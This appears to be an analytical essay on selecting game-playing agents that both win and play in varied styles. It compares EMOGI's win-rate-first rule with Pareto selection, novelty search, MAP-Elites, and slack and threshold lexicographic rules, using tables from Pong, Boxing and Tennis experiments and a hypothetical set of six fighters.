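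For the six original fighters, which have only one style score, the rule gives a complete ranking: A, B, C, F, D, E. With three places to fill, EMOGI keeps A, B and C, whereas NSGA-II kept A, D and E. This is a large improvement, and adding stylistic objectives would not undo it, because a losing policy can no longer be kept for being the best at something else. But A still ranks above B because of one extra win in a hundred matches. If training later produced many fighters that won 95% of the time and kept hardly any distance, they would take B's place.

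EMOGI's comparison uses distance only to choose between offspring whose win rates tie, although Shen and colleagues write that it selects offspring with higher values on both win rate and distance. Villin, Masuyama and Nojima (2021) point out in *Effects of Different Optimization Formulations in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that if equal win rates are rare, EMOGI works much like an algorithm that selects for win rate alone.

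### Style decides the last places

Under EMOGI's rule, all members of a non-dominated layer have the same win rate, and every layer of fighters that won 10 out of 10 matches comes before any layer of fighters that won 9. Style therefore affects which fighters survive only within the win-rate group where the places run out.

Suppose ten fighters compete for five places after playing 10 matches each. Three won 10, four won 9 and three won 8. The three with perfect records all survive, even if one is worse than another on every style objective. Two of the four with 9 wins also survive, chosen by style. The three with 8 wins are eliminated, however distinctive their styles are.

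Style becomes important when more policies have won every match than selection can keep. EMOGI then selects only among those policies, by applying ordinary NSGA-II to their styles. A studio would want the method to work this way, but this requires a game and an opponent that many policies can beat every time.

A similar rule has worked in genetic programming, where an evolutionary algorithm improves computer programs stored as trees. These trees tend to grow much larger than the task requires. In *Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure*, Luke and Panait (2002) made selection prefer the smaller of two trees only when both were equal in fitness or in rank. In two experiments, this reduced the size of the trees while fitness stayed good, particularly when combined with a limit on their depth. Using a secondary objective only to break ties can thus be enough to improve it, if ties are common.

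### More matches, fewer ties

EMOGI estimates a policy's win rate from its record of matches won, so the number of matches determines how often two policies have equal records. Shen and colleagues do not report how many matches each policy played during selection. When Villin and colleagues tested the method on the Atari game Boxing, they used 10.

Suppose that two fighters each truly win 90% of their matches. If each plays n matches, the probability that they win the same number is

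$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \left[\binom{n}{k}\, 0.9^k\, 0.1^{\,n-k}\right]^2$$

The chance of a tie is about 31% over 10 matches and 9% over 100. Otherwise, one fighter dominates the other by luck, whatever their styles. Ties are even rarer between fighters of middling strength. For example, two fighters that each have a true win rate of 50% tie in 18% of comparisons over 10 matches.

The effect on a population is larger. Of 50 fighters that each truly win 90% of the time, about 17 will have a perfect record after 10 matches, and EMOGI can compare those 17 by style. After 100 matches each, fewer than two on average will have the best record.

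The same calculation for A, B and C gives a stranger result. The table shows the case where EMOGI measures distance without error, so B always beats A in a tie, and C always beats B.

| | 10 matches | 100 matches | 1,000 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fighters that truly win 90% tie | 31% | 9% | 3% |
| B ranks above A | 69% | 44% | 18% |
| C ranks above B | 27% | under 1% | under 1% |

A studio that would give up one win in a hundred for a much better style prefers B to A. EMOGI usually ranks B higher after 10 matches and A higher after 1,000. Measuring win rate more precisely makes the outcome worse for this studio because it produces fewer ties, which EMOGI breaks in favour of B.

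Using fewer matches does not solve the problem. With 10 matches, the rule also ranks C above B in more than a quarter of comparisons, although C loses 20% of its matches and B only 6%. With a single match, B ranks above A 94% of the time, but E also ranks above D 60% of the time. This happens because D loses 60% of its matches, and each time it loses, it ties with E on win rate and ranks below E on distance.

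Short tests cause another problem. In the published algorithm, only new policies play evaluation matches, so a survivor keeps its old record even if that record was lucky. A fighter that truly wins 80% of its matches has an 11% chance of winning 10 out of 10, and after that no rival can have a better win rate. A fighter that truly wins 95% has a 40% chance of losing at least one of its 10 matches, and it will then rank below the weaker fighter for as long as both remain in the population. Playing more matches, or testing survivors again and adding the results to their records, would reduce the effect of luck. It would also remove many of the ties in win rate, and style affects the ranking only when there is a tie.

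So the number of evaluation matches controls how strictly EMOGI puts winning first. Engineers would normally choose this number based on the computing time available, and may not notice that it also affects how much style counts. A studio that wants to treat near-equal win rates as equal would do better to run more matches and then round the results, because it would then be choosing deliberately how small a difference to ignore. Rounded to the nearest 0.05, for example, A and B both have a win rate of 0.95, and B ranks first because of its distance.

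### Pong and Justice Online

Shen and colleagues tested EMOGI against the built-in opponents in the Atari game Pong and in Justice Online, a commercial multiplayer game. They compared it with A3C alone, which used reward weights that experienced game designers had tuned by hand. Each method trained for about one million episodes on Pong and 27 million on Justice Online.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and 21 points win the match. The two target styles were busy, measured by the share of frames in which the paddle moves, and lazy, measured by the share in which the agent takes no action. The training reward combined scoring points, moving the paddle and avoiding actions. Shen and colleagues label the main result "win rate", but the values are game scores, averaged over 10 runs. A negative score means the agent lost.

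| Pong agent | Average score | Frames with paddle moving | Frames without action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMOGI, busy | 15.2 | 95.4% | 5.5% |
| EMOGI, neutral | 13.6 | 55.7% | 53.1% |
| EMOGI, lazy | 18.2 | 0.8% | 96.6% |
| A3C, busy | −9.9 | 90.8% | 21.5% |
| A3C, neutral | −5.0 | 30.4% | 85.7% |
| A3C, lazy | 11.8 | 25.7% | 85.3% |

All three EMOGI agents won, but of the agents the designers tuned by hand, only the lazy one did. The EMOGI agents also differed more from each other in style. The designers' neutral agent behaved almost exactly like their lazy one.

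EMOGI's definition of win rate implies that it counted matches won. If so, the lazy, busy and neutral agents may well all have had perfect records, since an agent that usually wins by more than ten points will seldom lose a match. The variety in Pong would then come from ties for the highest win rate, where style decides the comparison. If EMOGI had compared policies by average score instead, the lazy agent's 18.2 would have made it dominate the other two regardless of style. They could still have survived if the population had room for them, but the rule would not have protected them.

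In Justice Online, the agent played a wizard with 17 possible actions against a fighter that was much harder to kill. The style scores were aggression and defence, as defined above. The results are averages over 30 runs.

| Justice Online agent | Win rate | Aggression | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMOGI, aggressive | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.032 |
| EMOGI, neutral | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.632 |
| EMOGI, defensive | 1.000 | 0.048 | 0.993 |
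| A3C, aggressive | 0.233 | 0.891 | 0.136 |
| A3C, neutral | 0.760 | 0.188 | 0.916 |
| A3C, defensive | 0.633 | 0.164 | 0.938 |

The aggressive EMOGI wizard attacked constantly and barely moved. The defensive one ran around the arena and won by hit-and-run, the style that had motivated the pairs. Of the hand-tuned wizards, the aggressive one did worst, losing more than three quarters of its matches.

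These results are impressive because they show that one training method can produce winning agents with very different styles. However, a perfect win rate over 30 runs is still an imprecise estimate. If each run was a single match, a wizard with a true win rate of 95% would have about a 21% chance of winning all 30.

The perfect records also show that winning and style conflicted little in this fight. A wizard could win every match while attacking constantly or while keeping its distance. The studio with fighters A and B has a harder problem, because more distance means fewer wins. The Justice Online results therefore give no evidence of how well EMOGI handles that tradeoff.

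### The comparison that EMOGI's first tests left out

The experiments do not isolate the effect of putting win rate first. Unlike hand-tuned A3C, EMOGI uses a population, combines and mutates networks, searches for reward weights automatically, and selects for style. Any of these differences could explain its advantage. The automatic search for weights is a strong candidate, because Shen and colleagues identify hand-tuning as the main difficulty, and the designers' agents failed as one would expect from badly chosen weights. Different reward weights also push policies towards different styles during training, before selection compares them.

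Ordinary Pareto dominance over win rate and the two styles would not have ruled out EMOGI's successful agents either. None of the three Justice Online wizards dominates another, and neither does any of the three Pong agents, even with average score in place of win rate. Ordinary Pareto selection would probably also have kept some agents that lose. These might have taken up places and training time, but we cannot tell from the published results how much harm this would have done.

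To test the effect of comparing win rate first, someone would have to run EMOGI twice, changing only the comparison, once with win rate first in every pair and once with win rate as an ordinary third objective. A third run selecting by win rate alone would show whether the style scores contribute anything. Shen and colleagues made neither comparison. Villin and colleagues noted that the argument for putting performance first still needed evaluating, and they ran these comparisons on Atari Boxing and Tennis.

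## Does priority for the main objective help? Tests on Atari Boxing and Tennis

Villin and colleagues ran EMOGI on Boxing and Tennis with five selection rules, including the original one and ordinary Pareto dominance. They concluded that putting performance first reduces the variety of the agents and can make them worse at the game. Their tables support only part of this. Putting performance first did lower the best score on Tennis, but on both games it gave the largest share of agents that played acceptably.

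### Five selection rules

The rules differ in what they compare when they decide which agents survive:

- *Performance alone* ranks agents by how well they play and ignores style.
- *Summed styles* adds up the style scores and ignores performance.
- *Styles only* applies Pareto dominance to the style scores and also ignores performance.
- *Priority* is EMOGI's own rule, which compares performance first and uses style to break ties.
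- *Equals* applies Pareto dominance to performance and the style scores together.

Villin and colleagues changed only how agents were selected. All the agents still trained on EMOGI's evolving rewards, which include a reward for winning, so an agent could learn to win even when selection was based only on styles.

In Boxing, the first player to land a set number of punches wins. If nobody does so within a minute, the player with more points wins. Villin and colleagues measured win rate over 10 matches and used the same two styles as in Justice Online: aggression (short matches) and defence (average distance from the opponent). They ran each rule six times for 50 rounds of evolution. The best scores and the shares in the table are averages over runs.

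| Boxing | Best win rate | Best aggression | Best defence | Share winning over 95% | Median hypervolume (worst to best run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance alone | 0.983 | 0.437 | 0.290 | 0.800 | – |
| Summed styles | 0.583 | 0.289 | 0.534 | 0.320 | – |
| Styles only | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.726 | 0.813 | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.65) |
| Priority | 1.000 | 0.514 | 0.605 | 1.000 | 0.39 (0.14 to 0.56) |
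| Equals | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.507 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.50) |

In Tennis, performance was the share of rallies won. The styles were aim (shots angled away from the opponent) and mobility (the distance the player covers per frame). Each rule again had six runs, this time of 30 rounds.

| Tennis | Best share of rallies won | Best aim | Best mobility | Share winning over half their rallies | Median hypervolume (worst to best run) |
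|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance alone | 0.484 | 0.661 | 0.483 | 0.500 | – |
| Summed styles | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.863 | 0.234 | – |
| Styles only | 0.839 | 0.929 | 0.898 | 0.242 | 0.94 (0.92 to 0.95) |
| Priority | 0.750 | 0.794 | 0.598 | 0.750 | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.58) |
| Equals | 0.854 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.398 | 0.77 (0.68 to 0.80) |

The two rules that reduce everything to one number did badly. In almost every run, their agents ended up playing similarly. When the styles were summed, agents drifted towards whichever was easier to learn. In Boxing this was defence, because an agent can keep its distance by running away but has to know how to beat its opponent to finish a match early. The rule therefore favoured fighters like E.

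The best Tennis score from performance alone was 0.484, the lowest of any method. Even summed styles, which ignores performance, reached 0.651. Villin and colleagues think performance alone explored too little because it eliminated agents that behaved unusually but did not yet play well.

### How far the tables support the conclusion

Boxing gives only weak evidence against priority. Priority and equals had the same median hypervolume, and all three multi-objective rules produced an agent with a perfect record. But every agent passed the 95% bar under priority, compared with only about half under equals. Equals reached somewhat more extreme styles. The styles-only rule produced clearly more varied agents than either, and more winners than equals, though fewer than priority.

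On Tennis, priority did reduce variety. Every run of equals had a larger hypervolume than every run of priority. With six runs of each, a separation this complete would occur only about once in 460 experiments if the choice of rule made no difference, so the difference is probably real despite the small number of runs.

Whether priority gives worse players depends on whether the studio wants one very strong opponent or many usable ones. The best Tennis agent won 75% of its rallies under priority, against 84% under styles only and 85% under equals. But three quarters of the priority agents won more than half their rallies, compared with about a quarter under styles only and 40% under equals. Villin and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis that priority usually gives better performance across the population, but they leave this out of their abstract.

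The difference in best scores is also less certain than the difference in hypervolume, because the tables don't show how much the best scores varied between runs. If ties were rare on Tennis, priority should have worked much like performance alone, but the best scores under the two rules were 0.750 and 0.484. Either ties were common enough to matter, or chance can move a six-run average by more than 0.25. In the second case, the gap of about 0.10 between priority and equals is very weak evidence that those two rules differ.

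Ties may explain why priority looked better on Boxing, since a test of 10 matches can leave many agents with perfect records. On Tennis, the share of rallies won can take many more values, so exact ties should be less common. Villin and colleagues don't report how many ties there were, so this is a guess.

The perfect share on Boxing should also be read with some caution. An agent passes the 95% bar only by winning all 10 matches, which can be partly luck. Villin and colleagues do not mention playing new matches before compiling the table. If they reused the records from selection, some of the agents that passed were probably weaker than their records suggested.

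### What the hypervolume covers

Villin and colleagues do not state which objectives or reference point they used to calculate hypervolume. This matters because the styles-only method has an obvious advantage if the calculation covers only the styles. An agent that loses every rally could then add to the hypervolume by running around more than the other agents.

The reported scores don't settle the question. When all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the reference point is zero, a set's hypervolume can't exceed its best score on any single objective. Every Tennis run with styles only had a hypervolume of at least 0.92, but the best mobility averaged 0.898 and the best share of rallies won averaged 0.839. Villin and colleagues must therefore have rescaled the scores or measured hypervolume from a different reference point.

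However the hypervolume was calculated, the Tennis result shows that it can be a poor measure of performance on the primary objective. The styles-only method had by far the largest hypervolume, but about 76% of its agents failed to win more than half their rallies.

### Styles that help an agent win

Villin and colleagues call the styles-only rule the best overall, but its good result on Boxing depends on the styles they chose. They plotted performance against style for the final populations of the best runs and found that aggressive boxers tended to win, while defence had little relation to winning. Selecting for aggression therefore also selected for winning. In Tennis, agents with good aim tended to win rallies, but more mobile agents tended to lose them. The results fit this pattern, with 81% of the styles-only agents passing the bar on Boxing and only 24% on Tennis.

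They use the same correlation to explain why equals did worse than styles only on Boxing. If the aggression objective already rewards winning, adding win rate as a third objective provides little new information but makes more agents non-dominated, which weakens selection. On Tennis, where mobility conflicted with winning, the extra objective helped.

In the studio's combat game, the only style is distance, which conflicts with winning. Styles only would therefore rank E first and A last.

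### Losing policies as stepping stones

The poor result for performance alone on Tennis resembles a much older problem in evolutionary computing. An algorithm that always keeps the candidates closest to the goal can get stuck, because the route to the goal may lead through candidates that score badly. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call these candidates stepping stones, and call an objective deceptive if following it leads the search away from them. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull, so you have to push your fingers further in before you can get them out.

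Fighter B, the closest of the six to hit-and-run, may have such a history. An agent that has learned only to stay out of reach plays like E and never wins. A clumsy brawler with a true win rate of 5% has a 40% chance of winning at least one of 10 matches. If it does, it dominates the evasive agent under EMOGI's rule, whatever their styles, even though the evasive agent might have needed only a few more rounds to learn to strike.

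Lehman and Stanley's remedy, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from those the algorithm has already seen. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here μ_i is the i-th nearest neighbour, and dist measures how much two behaviours differ. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared. The archive discourages the search from returning to behaviours it has already explored.

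If we describe each of the six fighters only by the distance it keeps, and take k = 2, A has a novelty of 0.525, E of 0.225 and D of 0.15. The other three score 0.075 or less. If novelty search kept three fighters, they would be A, D and E, the same three that NSGA-II keeps. They are a poor final choice but might be reasonable parents for the next generation.

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the algorithm rewarded the robot for finishing close to the goal, and another for finishing somewhere new. Dead ends near the goal made the first reward deceptive. Each version had up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

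| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 3 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

On the medium maze, rewarding novelty and rewarding closeness both always led to a solution, but novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than random selection. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) later reported tests on even harder mazes. Novelty search solved one maze in 85 of 100 runs and a still more deceptive one in 48 of 100, while a search guided by the objective never solved either.

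These mazes were designed to be deceptive, and novelty search has its own weakness. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could be novel by wandering off in endless directions, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2 of 100, so the open maze results don't support going back to the objective. A fighter could have the same problem in a large arena with many places to run to.

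The way a designer describes behaviour also matters. In one test, Lehman and Stanley treated two robots as alike if they finished equally far from the goal, even at opposite ends of the maze, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. But recording the robot's position 200 times per run, which makes the space of possible behaviours enormous, did not significantly slow the search. The studio would probably do better to reward unusual ways of fighting than unusual win rates, because very different fighters can win equally often.

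Designers can encourage varied behaviour without ignoring the objective completely. In *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*, Mouret and Doncieux (2012) compared the main ways of doing this on three robot tasks, with two ways of encoding the controllers. Encouraging variety substantially improved the search in all of them. Multi-objective methods, which make variety an objective alongside success at the task, worked best. A general measure of difference between behaviours did at least as well as measures designed for each task, so a studio might not need to name its styles in advance. Villin and colleagues propose something similar for future work, because they found it hard to define good style scores.

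Lehman and Stanley, citing earlier research, argue that several objectives can help because a search that is stuck on one may still make progress on another, which may get it unstuck. They add that multi-objective algorithms can still be deceived and that extra objectives sometimes make a problem harder. EMOGI's priority rule mostly prevents progress on style from helping a stuck search, because that progress counts only between agents with equal win rates.

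In the maze experiments, robots could improve only through evolution. EMOGI's Atari agents also learn by reinforcement learning between rounds of selection, so they can get better at winning even if selection ignores win rate. This leaves selection freer to favor variety. Reinforcement learning may also get an agent past a dead end that would stop evolution alone, so the maze results probably overstate how much harm strict priority does in EMOGI.

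### Keeping the best fighter in each style range

Novelty search gives up priority for winning to explore. Quality-diversity search tries to keep both by making candidates compete on performance only against others with a similar style. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the aim of quality-diversity search as a collection of solutions that each perform well and together are diverse. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best-known method, MAP-Elites, in detail. One of its examples is a search for chess programs, with win percentage as the performance measure and aggressiveness of play as one aspect of style.

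The designer first chooses the style measures and divides their values into ranges. Each combination of ranges forms a cell, which can hold one candidate. The algorithm creates some random candidates, evaluates them and puts each in the cell that matches its style. It then repeats three steps:

1. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there.
2. It measures the copy's performance and style.
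3. It puts the copy in the cell for its style if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the occupant, which it then discards.

Suppose the studio divides distance into thirds. A is alone in the lowest range. B and F share the middle range, and B wins more often than F. C, D and E share the highest, and C wins most often of the three. MAP-Elites therefore keeps A, B and C.

EMOGI keeps the same three when it has three places, but for a different reason. If W is a fighter's win rate, the MAP-Elites rule is

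$$\pi \text{ replaces } \pi' \iff \text{cell}(\pi) = \text{cell}(\pi') \ \text{ and } \ W > W'$$

In MAP-Elites, style determines which fighters compete for the same place and win rate decides between them, the reverse of EMOGI's order. If training produced a new fighter at (0.96, 0.05), EMOGI would keep it along with A and B and delete C, the fighter that keeps the most distance. MAP-Elites would replace A with the new fighter and keep B and C.

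MAP-Elites also differs from Pareto dominance in assuming no preferred direction for style, so covering short distances matters as much as covering long ones. A fighter at (0.96, 0.60) would dominate A, but A would keep its cell because the two fight at different ranges. This suits a studio that wants varied opponents, but a studio that always prefers more distance would have no use for A once it had the other fighter.

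The choice of ranges can change the result a lot. With quarters instead of thirds, B, C and F fall in the same range, where B wins most often, and D wins more often than E in the top range. MAP-Elites then keeps A, B and D, so the studio loses C and gains a fighter that loses most of its matches. If the ranges are narrow enough to separate all six fighters, MAP-Elites keeps them all. E survives because no other fighter keeps as much distance, which is also why it survives under Pareto dominance. F survives too, even though C dominates it.

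Weak candidates in distant cells can still be useful as parents. A changed copy goes in the cell that matches its own style, so a child of E that comes a little closer and lands some hits could end up in B's range and compete there. Mouret and Clune found this kind of movement in a test where neural networks had to recognise patterns on a small artificial retina. They traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen final networks and found that it often passed through many distant cells.

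In the same test, Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance, giving each 20 runs with the same number of evaluations. The best network found by MAP-Elites performed better than the best one found by the other algorithm. They think this is because the retina problem is deceptive. They describe their data as preliminary, and the test involved no game or reinforcement learning. However, the result resembles the one on Tennis, where using performance alone gave the lowest best score.

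Quality-diversity methods can also give some priority to success. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a variant of MAP-Elites Success, which gives candidates that achieve the task priority as parents. In the combat game, the studio could count winning more than half of the matches as success. A, B and C would then have priority over D and E as parents, but a slightly higher win rate would give A no priority over B. It is difficult to find a definition of success, a performance measure and a description of behaviour that together produce a large and varied collection. This normally takes an expert, so the 2026 method instead tries many sampled combinations of performance measure and behaviour description.

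### One rule for the search and another for the final choice

EMOGI's priority rule could be used during training, to decide which policies to keep and breed from, or afterwards, to decide which of the finished policies the studio should ship. A rule for the final choice should match the studio's preferences, but a rule for training only has to lead to policies that the studio will like, and it can do so by keeping some that nobody would ship.

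Novelty search uses the goal only to decide which robot counts as a solution. It never rewards a robot for approaching the goal, but it checks whether each robot has reached it and stops when one has.

The case for discarding dominated policies also concerns the final choice. The studio has no reason to ship F when it has C, but F may still be useful to the search. F's network may need only a few changes to become an excellent fighter, while further changes to C's may not improve it.

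On this view, the evidence from Tennis counts against using priority during the search but doesn't bear on using it to make the final choice. A studio could treat the objectives as equals during training, so that unusual agents survive, and then put winning first when it picks from the results. Based on the averages Villin and colleagues report, its best agent would win 85% of its rallies, compared with 75% if the studio used priority throughout.

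However, the studio might have fewer agents to pick from. In a population of 50, the reported shares would give about 12 acceptable Tennis agents under styles only, 38 under priority and 20 under equals. Twenty would be plenty for choosing three or four opponents if they played in different styles. But Villin and colleagues measured the variety of whole populations, including the agents that lose. On Tennis, where mobility makes winning harder, the acceptable agents may all stand still and aim well. They could have checked this by measuring the variety of the acceptable agents alone.

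Separating the two rules works best if the algorithm saves every policy it evaluates, including those it removes from the population. Mouret and Clune recorded every candidate from the algorithms they compared with MAP-Elites, then picked the best one for each cell. Such a record would take some extra storage, but it would let the studio recover B even if NSGA-II had deleted it in an early round. The recovered B would still lack any improvements that further training might have brought.

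## Lexicographic order, slack and thresholds

A studio that puts winning first when choosing among its trained fighters must also decide how strictly to apply that priority. It could refuse to give up any wins for style, accept a small loss, or ignore differences in win rate above a set level. Of the six fighters, the studio would pick A under strict priority, B if it accepts a small loss, and C if it requires a win rate of 75%.

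All three rules are easy to apply to a finished table of fighters. Training an agent to follow them is much harder, because the studio judges whole matches while the agent chooses one action at a time.

### Three rules and the fighters they pick

Under strict lexicographic order, which EMOGI uses for each of its styles, distance counts only when win rates are equal. A therefore ranks first, so the studio ships A and gives up 0.50 of distance for 0.01 of win rate. A would still rank first if it won only one more match in a million.

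Slack is the loss of win rate that the studio accepts in return for more distance. The rule finds the best available win rate W*, keeps every fighter within the slack δ of it, and picks the one that keeps the most distance:

$$\text{maximise } d \ \text{ among policies with } \ W \ge W^* - \delta$$

W is a fighter's win rate and d is its distance. The best win rate is 0.95, so with a slack of 0.02 a fighter needs a win rate of at least 0.93 to qualify. Only A and B qualify, and B keeps more distance.

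A threshold τ is a win rate above which further wins no longer count. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define the rule by clipping every objective except the last at its threshold before comparing. For the combat game this gives

$$\pi \succ \pi' \iff \min(W,\tau) > \min(W',\tau) \ \text{ or } \ \big(\min(W,\tau) = \min(W',\tau) \ \text{ and } \ d > d'\big)$$

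With a threshold of 0.75, the win rates of A, B, C and F all count as 0.75. C keeps the most distance of the four, so the studio ships C.

| Fighter picked | Slack | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | under 0.01 | above 0.94 |
| B | 0.01 to just under 0.15 | above 0.80, up to 0.94 |
| C | 0.15 to just under 0.55 | above 0.40, up to 0.80 |
| D | 0.55 to just under 0.95 | above 0, up to 0.40 |
| E | 0.95 or more | 0 |

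The studio only needs to know roughly which row it belongs in, since any slack from 0.01 to just under 0.15 leads to B.

For a fixed set of fighters, a slack of δ picks the same fighter as a threshold of W* − δ. The two rules can pick different fighters when the best win rate changes. Tercan and Prabhu compare a traveller who accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest possible with one who needs to arrive within 30 minutes. If the studio made the opponent so tough that no fighter won more than 60% of its matches, a threshold of 0.75 would use style only to break ties, because below the threshold the rule is strict lexicographic order. A slack of 0.02 would still let style decide between fighters within 0.02 of the best win rate. If training produced a fighter at (1.00, 0.05), a slack of 0.02 would eliminate both A and B, while a threshold of 0.93 would still pick B.

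Slack also depends on how accurately the studio knows the best win rate. If 50 fighters each truly win 90% of their matches and each plays 100, the best record will typically be about 96 wins, through luck. A slack of 0.02 then requires 94 wins, which only about six of the fighters will have, although all 50 are equally good. A threshold of 0.88 would admit about 40.

Both rules can select a dominated fighter. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a fighter at (0.76, 0.70) ties with C, although C dominates it. The studio can prevent this choice by using the full win rate to break any ties that remain at the end.

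### Pairwise tolerance can go round in a circle

Evolutionary algorithms mostly compare policies two at a time, so a designer might build the slack into each comparison. If two win rates differ by no more than 0.02, the fighter with more distance counts as better. Otherwise, the fighter with the higher win rate does. This rule can fail, as an example with three new fighters shows.

| Fighter | Win rate | Distance kept |
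|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.900 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.885 | 0.5 |
| Far | 0.870 | 0.9 |

Middle beats Close, because their win rates differ by only 0.015, which is within the tolerance, and Middle keeps more distance. Far beats Middle for the same reason. But Close beats Far, because the two small differences add up to a win-rate difference of 0.03, which is more than the tolerance.

A studio that compared two of these fighters and then matched the winner against the third could end up with any of them, depending on which pair it compared first. Non-dominated sorting, which NSGA-II uses, would fail on this set because each fighter loses to one of the others, leaving the first layer empty. The six original fighters have the same problem at a tolerance of 0.14, where B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

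Measuring slack from the best available win rate avoids the cycle. The best is 0.90, so a slack of 0.02 admits Close and Middle but not Far, and the studio picks Middle.

But the choice now depends on which other fighters are available. If the studio deletes Close, which it wasn't going to ship, the best win rate drops to 0.885, Far qualifies, and the studio picks Far. During training, an algorithm that kept only the fighter it picked in each round, and measured the next round's slack from that fighter, could lose 0.015 of win rate every round. After ten rounds it would have lost 0.15, even though it never accepted a loss of more than 0.02 at once. Recording the highest win rate seen so far, and always measuring slack from that, prevents the drift.

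A threshold has neither problem, since a fighter's clipped win rate depends only on that fighter. Rounding every win rate to a fixed grid also avoids both problems, but its cutoffs are arbitrary. Rounded to the nearest 0.05, a win rate of 0.874 becomes 0.85 and one of 0.876 becomes 0.90, so a difference of 0.002 counts as much as one of 0.05.

### Strict priority has no utility function

The case for keeping the whole Pareto front assumed that the designer has a utility function, even if nobody can write it down. A studio with strict lexicographic priorities has no such function, at least if win rate and distance can each take any value between 0 and 1.

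To see why, suppose some function u reproduces the strict order. For any win rate w, u(w, 1) must be greater than u(w, 0), which leaves a gap between them. For a higher win rate w′, even the fighter that keeps no distance must rank above every fighter with win rate w, so u(w′, 0) is greater than u(w, 1), and the gaps for different win rates never overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so we can match each win rate with a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, because we can put all the fractions in a numbered list and can't do this with the real numbers. So u cannot exist.

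The same argument applies below any threshold above zero, where the thresholded rule is also strict.

This difficulty does not arise for a finite table. The studio could number the six fighters from 6 to 1, best to worst, or use a weighted sum, W + εd, with a small enough weight ε on distance. If every fighter plays 100 matches, two unequal win rates differ by at least 0.01, so any ε below 0.01 reproduces the strict order. But true win rates can differ by less than that. Whatever ε the studio chooses, a fighter that loses ε/4 of win rate and gains 0.5 of distance moves up under the weighted sum and down under the strict order.

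Strict priority violates an assumption of expected utility theory called continuity. Under continuity, if option A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. A studio that puts win rate strictly first would rank three fighters in the order A (0.95, 1.0), B (0.95, 0.5) and C (0.50, 1.0), where the first number is the win rate. Any lottery between A and C with a chance of C wins less than 95% of the time, so it is worse than B. If there is no chance of C, the lottery is just A, which is better than B, so no lottery is exactly as good as B.

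*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends a theorem by Hausner to Markov decision processes. The theorem shows that preferences that violate continuity but satisfy the other assumptions correspond to lists of utilities in lexicographic order instead of single numbers. The paper also identifies a condition under which no single reward can represent the preferences, so the reward needs two components.

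A strict priority, if anyone really had one, would be a counterexample to the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising a single expected reward. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that nobody does. A studio that refused to give up one win in a billion matches for a fighter with perfect style would seem unreasonable, and any studio that accepts such a trade has an exchange rate between wins and style, however extreme.

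The missing function matters for training because most deep reinforcement learning follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises some number fastest. Strict priority provides no single number to raise. An agent that waited for the gradient of its win rate to vanish before optimizing distance might never start, because it estimates that gradient from a limited number of matches, and a noisy estimate is almost never exactly zero.

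### Thresholds applied to single actions

The earliest algorithms extended Q-learning rather than using gradients of this kind. For every state s and action a, Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

In *Multi-criteria reinforcement learning* (1998), Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári gave the agent one such estimate per objective and clipped each at a threshold:

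$$\hat{Q}_i(s,a) = \min\big(\tau_i,\ Q_i(s,a)\big)$$

In each state, the agent clips its estimates for the primary objective at a threshold and keeps the actions with the highest clipped estimate. Actions that reach the threshold tie, so the secondary objectives can decide between them. The agent filters the remaining actions in the same way for each subsequent objective except the last, which has no threshold and determines the final choice.

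Their method clips the estimates both during learning and when it picks an action. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this treats an inequality as an equation. For example, an action might lead with equal probability to a position where the fighter always wins or to one where it wins half the time. The true win rate is 0.75, which meets a threshold of 0.75. An agent that clips before averaging would average 0.75 and 0.50, get 0.625, and wrongly reject the action. According to Tercan and Prabhu, Li and Czarnecki found this bias especially harmful with neural networks, so they learned unclipped estimates and used slack instead of fixed thresholds.

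Another difficulty is that the designer sets a threshold for the whole match, whereas Q(s, a) estimates only the reward still to come. In a match of three rounds, the studio might give a reward of 1 for each round won and set a threshold of 2. A fighter that wins the first two rounds has met the threshold, but its estimate for the third round can't exceed 1, so the agent treats the threshold as unmet and ignores style.

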